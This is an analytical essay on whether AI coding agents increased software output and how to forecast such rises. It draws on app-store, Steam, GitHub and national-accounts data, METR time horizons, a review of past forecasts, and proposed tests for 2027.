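US national accounts, which Malo and colleagues also examined, show no shift towards firms building their own software. Between 2022 and 2025, in-house software fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent of firms' software investment, while ready-made software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 percent. The rest, which is mainly software that firms commission from others, fell from 39.7 to 37.1 percent.

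But these accounts would not capture the rise in output per developer that coding agents are supposed to cause. Nobody sells in-house software, so it has no market price, and statisticians value it by what firms pay their developers. Suppose a bank pays a team $1.5 million a year to build internal tools. The team finishes ten tools in the first year and, with agents, 30 in the second. Recorded investment is $1.5 million in both years. If the bank then cuts the team in half and gets 15 tools a year, recorded investment falls by half, even though the bank is producing more tools than before it had agents.

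Subscriptions to coding agents could distort the comparison further. If statisticians count them as ready-made software, a firm that uses them to build more of its own tools will appear to rely more on purchased ones. The data also end in 2025, before the fastest growth in coding activity. The falling share of in-house software is therefore very weak evidence that firms are building less. The rise in ready-made software is better evidence that they haven't stopped buying, because those figures record purchases.

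## Could the rise have been forecast, and what would show the next one?

In February 2025, when supervised agents first came into wide use, a forecaster could reasonably have predicted that more software would follow. The date and size of the rise were much harder to predict, because the counts from registries, app stores and GitHub sped up at different times, from three to nineteen months later. National accounts may never show much of the rise.

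### How long did each count take to rise?

Most of the dates below come from series described earlier. The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* reports that new apps in Apple's store were up 60 percent in December 2025 from a year earlier, after three nearly flat years. Campbell's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (2026) reports that GitHub commits doubled between April and August 2026.

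| Series | When growth clearly sped up | Months after February 2025 | Main doubt about the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Ruby packages | May 2025 | 3 | Other months fit nearly as well |
| New Rust and PHP packages | August 2025 or later | 6 or more | August was the last month tested |
| Public commits | September 2025 to March 2026 | 7 to 13 | Only two weekly totals |
| New apps on Apple's store | December 2025 | 10 | A slower rise had begun by spring |
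| All GitHub commits | About June 2026 | 16 | GitHub has changed its counts |
| New games on Steam | September 2026 | 19 | Part of the rise may be seasonal |

New apps on Apple's store took off about six months before GitHub's sharpest rise in commits, although software output should follow coding activity. Commits rose in at least two stages, and the first may have begun before the surge in apps, but two weekly totals are too few to tell. Python packages fit the expected order worst, since their best-fitting date is six months before agents arrived.

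The delay also depends on which event it is measured from. Apple's surge came ten months after the first supervised agents, seven months after the first unattended ones, and about one month after Opus 4.5. This single episode is consistent with two explanations. If Opus 4.5 was the main cause, the next big improvement in models could raise app counts within weeks. If developers needed ten months to learn how to work with agents, an unfamiliar kind of tool could take just as long to raise them.

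Even if forecasters agreed on a starting point, they would have only one observed delay for each series, so they couldn't tell how much delays vary. If the next delay comes from the same distribution, it is as likely to be longer than this one as shorter. Developers already have agents, which should shorten the next delay, but Valve's review queue could lengthen it for games.

Publication adds further delay. Commits picked up around June, but GitHub didn't announce the doubling until 20 August, and its *Octoverse* (2026) gave the yearly totals on 28 October. The rise is unlikely to be the result of a change in how commits are counted. Campbell says the extra traffic caused capacity failures and an outage, and Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that GitHub needed another 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage.

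### Extending a capability trend

One way to forecast is to extend the trend in METR's time horizons. Malo and colleagues tested this by fitting a trend to leading models from 2023 and 2024 and comparing it with models released after agents arrived. All eight later models had longer 50 percent horizons than the trend predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. At the later pace of one doubling every 129 days, that is about eight months of progress.

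All eight models beat the old trend, but this is closer to one observation of faster progress than to eight. Companies build each model on what they learned from earlier ones, so once progress had sped up, every later model was likely to beat the old trend. The results therefore can't be treated like eight independent coin flips, which have a 1 in 256 chance of all landing heads.

Malo and colleagues then extended two trends into the future, a faster one fitted to models since 2023 and a slower one fitted to models since 2019.

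| Task length in human time | 50% success, faster trend | 50% success, slower trend | 80% success, both trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | December 2026 | November 2027 | |
| Working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | November 2028 | September 2028 to August 2030 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | | | January 2030 to August 2032 |

The range for the September 2027 date is April 2027 to February 2028. It comes from repeatedly resampling the models, so it allows for an unusual choice of models but not of tasks. The first date in the table looks about right, since METR found in November that recent models could finish roughly week-long work tasks, though on a new set of tasks. At METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, month-long tasks would follow about seven months later, around the middle of 2027.

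None of these is a date for when releases will rise. Suppose a clinic asks an agent for a new booking system, a month-long task that the agent has an even chance of completing. Someone has to check whether it succeeded. If it did, the clinic still has to move its patients' records, check the security and find someone to fix the system when it breaks. Malo and colleagues make a similar point, that a product combines many tasks and has to keep working after release. Steam's figures support this caution, since the number of new games stayed close to its old trend for a year and a half while horizons were growing about sevenfold a year.

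Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work, which a single figure doesn't show. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected them to be four times longer. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons are a third to a half as long as on METR's. A model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of about 200 hours on the easily checked tasks and three to five hours on the company tasks. A forecaster using the ten-hour figure would expect too few clones and rewrites, and too much progress on companies' everyday work.

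Horizons also leave out cost. Malo and colleagues report that the cheapest run to solve at least 60 percent of the tasks in the Aider coding benchmark cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. For hobbyists, who pay for their own tools, this 39-fold fall in price may matter more than the ability to complete longer tasks. The drop came a few months before Apple's surge, but a single case is weak evidence that price drops predict rises in app counts.

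### Extending an output series

Forecasters can extend the past trend in software releases instead of inferring releases from AI capability. This works well until the trend changes. The number of new apps on Apple's store grew by just under 5 percent a year between 2022 and 2024. Extending that rate in early 2025 would have given about 480,000 new apps for 2025 and 500,000 for 2026. The store actually added nearly 600,000 in 2025 and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026 alone.

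Redoing a forecast after the rise has begun makes it more accurate, but only about growth that people can already see. Applying 2025's 30 percent growth to 2026 would have predicted 780,000 new apps, still well below the store's pace. Applying the first quarter's 84 percent growth would have predicted about 1.1 million, close to that pace, but by the time that figure was available the surge was several months old.

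A fast-growing series can also lead forecasters to expect too much. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, February 2026) put Claude Code's share of public GitHub commits at 4 percent and predicted that it would exceed 20 percent of daily commits by the end of the year. The share had been 0.7 percent in late September 2025. A straight line through those two figures reaches about 12 or 13 percent by the end of December 2026, while growth at a constant percentage rate passes 20 percent by midsummer, so the forecast depended more on the choice of curve than on the data.

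The forecast looks likely to fail on credited commits. Amplifying (2026) attributed 136.1 million public commits and pull requests to agents by 28 August, 77 percent of them to Claude Code. By 1 December, it had raised the total to 225.8 million and Claude Code's share to 83 percent. Claude Code's count therefore rose by about 6 million a week. That is a little over 10 percent of March's 57.8 million public commits a week, and the share is lower if public commits have grown since. Claude Code may well have contributed to more than 20 percent of commits, counting uncredited work, but the forecasters' 4 percent starting point was also far below its actual contribution, so growth still falls short of the forecast.

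### Combining capability, adoption and attenuation

A third method estimates each step between a better tool and a new release. The earlier adoption rule gives the rise among established developers, once the gain has shrunk on its way from code to releases. Newcomers add to that:

rise in releases = a × (g − 1) + n

Here a is the adopters' share of earlier releases, g is the factor by which they multiply their releases, and n is newcomers' releases as a share of the old total. For g, the table uses the earlier range, a rise of zero to 25 percent among users of supervised agents. The other inputs are invented.

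| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters' share of earlier releases (a) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Rise in adopters' releases (g − 1) | 0% | 12% | 25% |
| Contribution of established developers | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Contribution of newcomers (n) | 0% | 20% | 90% |
| Rise in total releases | 0% | 25% | 105% |

Apple's doubling in the first half of 2026 fits only the high case, in which newcomers supply 90 of the 105 points. A forecaster who knew exactly how much agents helped professional developers would still have missed most of such a rise. This method is the best of the three because it shows which number the forecast depends on, though that number is hard to find. One possible source is the count of new developer accounts at app stores. People need an account before they can publish, so registrations should jump before the number of new apps does, but the stores would have to publish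 the figures.

### How well did forecasters do?

In March 2025, Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast on the subject, predicting that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. He also thought AI might be writing essentially all code within twelve months (Daring Fireball, *Claim Chowder*, 2026). He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

The forecast's six months had passed by September 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* graded it "False in the relevant sense", adding that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. In October, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* doubted that the forecast had come true even if it was read generously, as a claim about Anthropic alone. That month, the head of Claude Code told NPR that AI wrote most of Anthropic's code, but declined to give a percentage.

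Anthropic's later figures, over 80 percent in May 2026 and over 90 percent in September, suggest that it passed 90 percent between those months. If so, the forecast came true for one company 14 to 18 months after Amodei made it. It was still far from true for programmers in general, because agents had started only a little over 40 percent of GitHub's pull requests that September. The forecast also didn't cover how much software people would release.

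That timing fits a rule of thumb in Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, found that things company leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen. He found that most other people had expected too little:

| Outcome | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a mathematics test | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
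| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also expected test scores to rise by a constant number of points, but early on they tend to multiply, so going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. A cautious forecaster could easily repeat the first error with app counts by averaging the growth rates from before and after 2025.

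Forecasters underestimated some results but not all. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. For a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6, and for a cybersecurity test the forecast was 20 points too low. The biggest errors were on tests of capability. Todd and most other forecasters were right about the wider economy, where effects arrive late, in predicting that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Software releases fall between capability tests and the wider economy, so neither record applies directly to forecasts of them.

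#### The AI Futures Project's revision

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts often enough for readers to see what changed them. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to 75 percent. They could measure the pace because the scenario gave dated numbers, which most predictions about AI and software lack.

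In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an AI so useful that its maker would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August the AI Futures Project had a new preferred method, which works as follows with Kokotajlo's numbers:

1. AI currently makes coding 2 times as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it.
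2. That gain doubles every five months.
3. An automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast, a gain of 19.
4. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to spring 2028.

Extrapolating trends in time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three methods himself, and the project acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

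In August, even the most aggressive model used by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Three months later, METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled surprised them. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) converts that estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, while their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

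Moving the date forward was reasonable, but the size of the move depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR's overall figure is only 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI accounts for 80 percent of that acceleration, the speed-up from AI is about 1.3, which would have been much less surprising. The forecast also concerns research inside AI companies. Faster research should bring better coding tools sooner, but it doesn't determine how many people will use them to publish software.

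#### Forecasts about apps and releases

Forecasting sites seem to have hosted few questions about counts of apps, repositories or releases, so there is no real record of how accurate such forecasts are. The nearest example is Metaculus' *How many hours a week will coders report using GPT-X Codex* (2021), which drew 49 forecasters. Their median forecast was about four hours a week, and the question was to resolve in February 2026 from a Twitter poll by the economist Robin Hanson. The question is about how much programmers use AI tools, so even a perfect forecast would reveal little about software output.

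A question about app counts, such as whether 2026 would set a record for new apps on Apple's store, would need to name its data source, because the answer could depend on it. Sensor Tower puts the record at 890,000, set in 2016, and the store is on pace to pass that easily. But Birchtree's *2026 is on pace for more than 1 million new app* (2026) gives 1.1 million for 2016, which would make 2026 roughly a tie.

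### How soon would a rise stand out?

A forecaster also needs to know how long to wait before an unchanged count means anything. Suppose a store's monthly count of new apps varies around a known trend, with a standard deviation of 8 percent. Averaging several months reduces the noise, because high and low months partly cancel. The standard error of an average over m months is 8/√m percent. If a rise stands out once it is twice the standard error, the number of months needed is

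m = (2 × 8 / rise)²

A 15 percent rise takes 1.1 months to notice, which means waiting two whole months. A 3 percent rise takes 28.4 months, which means waiting 29. Even after these waits, the forecaster has only about an even chance of noticing the rise, because half the time the observed average will be a little below the true rise. The table also gives the wait for an 80 percent chance.

| True rise | Even chance of noticing | 80% chance | 80% chance, with correlated errors |
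|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 15% | 2 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 10% | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| 3% | 29 months | 58 months | 171 months |

The last column is for the case where half of each month's error carries over into the next. If a popular video course leads thousands of beginners to publish apps in March, others taking the course will publish in April or May. Those months will be high for the same reason as March, so they provide little new evidence. Over a long period, three months with this much carryover provide about as much evidence as one independent month.

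The forecaster also never knows the trend exactly, which matters most for small rises. If the estimate of the old growth rate is too low by about 2.5 percentage points a year, the average count over 29 months will appear 3 percent above trend even without a real rise. This error grows as the forecaster waits longer.

A 3 percent rise is realistic. If developers responsible for 15 percent of releases adopt agents and release 20 percent more, total releases rise by 3 percent. Monthly noise would have hidden a rise that small on any chart in 2025. But Apple's doubling was visible at once, so noise doesn't explain why that surge was hard to forecast.

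### Which indicators are most useful?

The table ranks indicators by how well each would confirm a new rise in software output. The order is a judgement based on the weaknesses described in earlier sections. Delay is the time between a change in how people develop software and a usable figure.

| Rank | Indicator | Delay | Coverage | Ease of inflation | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
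| 1 | New apps that reach a small, fixed audience | 3 months or more | Public apps | Hard without fake ratings | A store promotes new apps more |
| 2 | Releases by a fixed group of developers | 1 to 2 months | Public projects | Moderate | Automatic publishing |
| 3 | New packages with a second release in 90 days | 3 months or more | Reusable code | Moderate | Scripted spam |
| 4 | New listings on several stores | Weeks | Public apps and games | Easy | Clones, cleared review queues |
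| 5 | Finished tasks inside companies | Many months | Private software | Hard unless it becomes a target | Smaller tasks |
| 6 | Merged pull requests | Almost none | Public and private code | Easy | A pull request for every small task |
| 7 | Commits | Almost none | Public and private code | Very easy | Agents save smaller steps |
| 8 | Commits credited to AI | Almost none | Public code | Very easy | A tool changes its default credit line |
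| 9 | Time horizon | Moves first, by an unknown amount | Test tasks | Moderate | A new set of tasks |

For early warning, the table is more useful read from the bottom up. Time horizons may move first, but they are listed last because they can't confirm that anyone has released anything. The table omits downloads and software spending because they respond too late and are affected by too many other factors.

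Small samples can also cause false alarms. Amplifying found a sign of an agent on 21 percent of 600 recent public pull requests in August and on 17.8 percent of 1,990 in December. Chance alone could produce a gap of nearly four points between samples of those sizes, so the drop of 3.2 points doesn't show that agent use fell.

### Proposed tests for 2027

The following tests are proposals, with thresholds chosen before the results are known. A result between the two thresholds would leave the matter open.

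| Measurement | Check in | Supports a large, lasting rise | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New apps on Apple's store, January to June 2027 (Sensor Tower) | August 2027 | Over 840,000 | Under 620,000 |
| New Steam games a month, March to May 2027 (SteamDB) | June 2027 | Over 3,700 | Under 2,900 |
| New iOS apps a month with ten ratings after three months, January to March 2027 | July 2027 | Over 16,500 | Under 12,000 |
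| Releases by 10,000 developers who published in 2026, first half of 2027 against first half of 2026 | August 2027 | Up over 50% | Up under 10% |

The thresholds for Apple separate faster growth from a one-off jump. They are about 50 and 10 percent above the 560,000 apps of early 2026, like the two growth rates in the earlier invented example. If the total is below 620,000, the 2026 surge was mostly a single jump, and the case for a lasting change in the growth rate is weak.

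On its old trend, Steam would add about 2,480 games a month by April 2027, and the thresholds are roughly 50 and 15 percent above that. The test uses spring months so that a busy autumn isn't mistaken for a lasting jump. If the count falls below 2,900, the November 2026 record was probably a temporary burst. Valve's review times should be reported with the result, because clearing a backlog of submissions could push the count past a threshold even if developers weren't making more games.

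The third test is whether more new apps find at least a small audience than the roughly 11,000 a month that did in early 2026. The fourth excludes newcomers, so it shows whether established developers are releasing more. The researchers should choose those developers at the start and keep them all in the group, including any who later stop publishing. If Apple's count passes its test but the fourth test fails, the most likely explanation is that AI has brought in new developers without making established ones much more productive.

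One pass among the four tests is not enough evidence to announce a step change. If each test had an independent 5 percent chance of passing by accident, the chance of at least one false pass would be 19 percent, and the chance of two or more would be 1.4 percent. A change that affected several counts together, such as a fashion for making AI apps, would make two or more false passes more likely, so two passes are stronger evidence when they come from different kinds of software.

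Malo and colleagues propose checking later whether customers are building software instead of buying it. By 2028, they would use comparable surveys to check whether more than 18.6 percent of people building in-house software are replacing paid vendors. They would also look for categories of narrow tools in which people keep using an alternative and buy less of the commercial product. They say that an increase in repositories would not be enough evidence on its own.

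Malo and colleagues expect the most exposed vendors to be under pressure by 2031 on prices, packaging, revenue or the number of users customers pay for, if customers really can build a replacement or switch. These vendors should be compared with those selling less exposed products, since a recession would hurt both. If agents keep improving while replacement of paid products stays flat through both dates, they would consider the strong form of their warning wrong.

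Their 2028 test needs a threshold, because a rise from 18.6 to 19 percent would pass. Chance could produce a difference of about one point between two surveys of this size, and a different mix of respondents could produce a larger one. A stricter version, also only a proposal, would require at least 25 percent in 2028 and purchase records showing that some of the same organisations had stopped paying for the products they said they had replaced.
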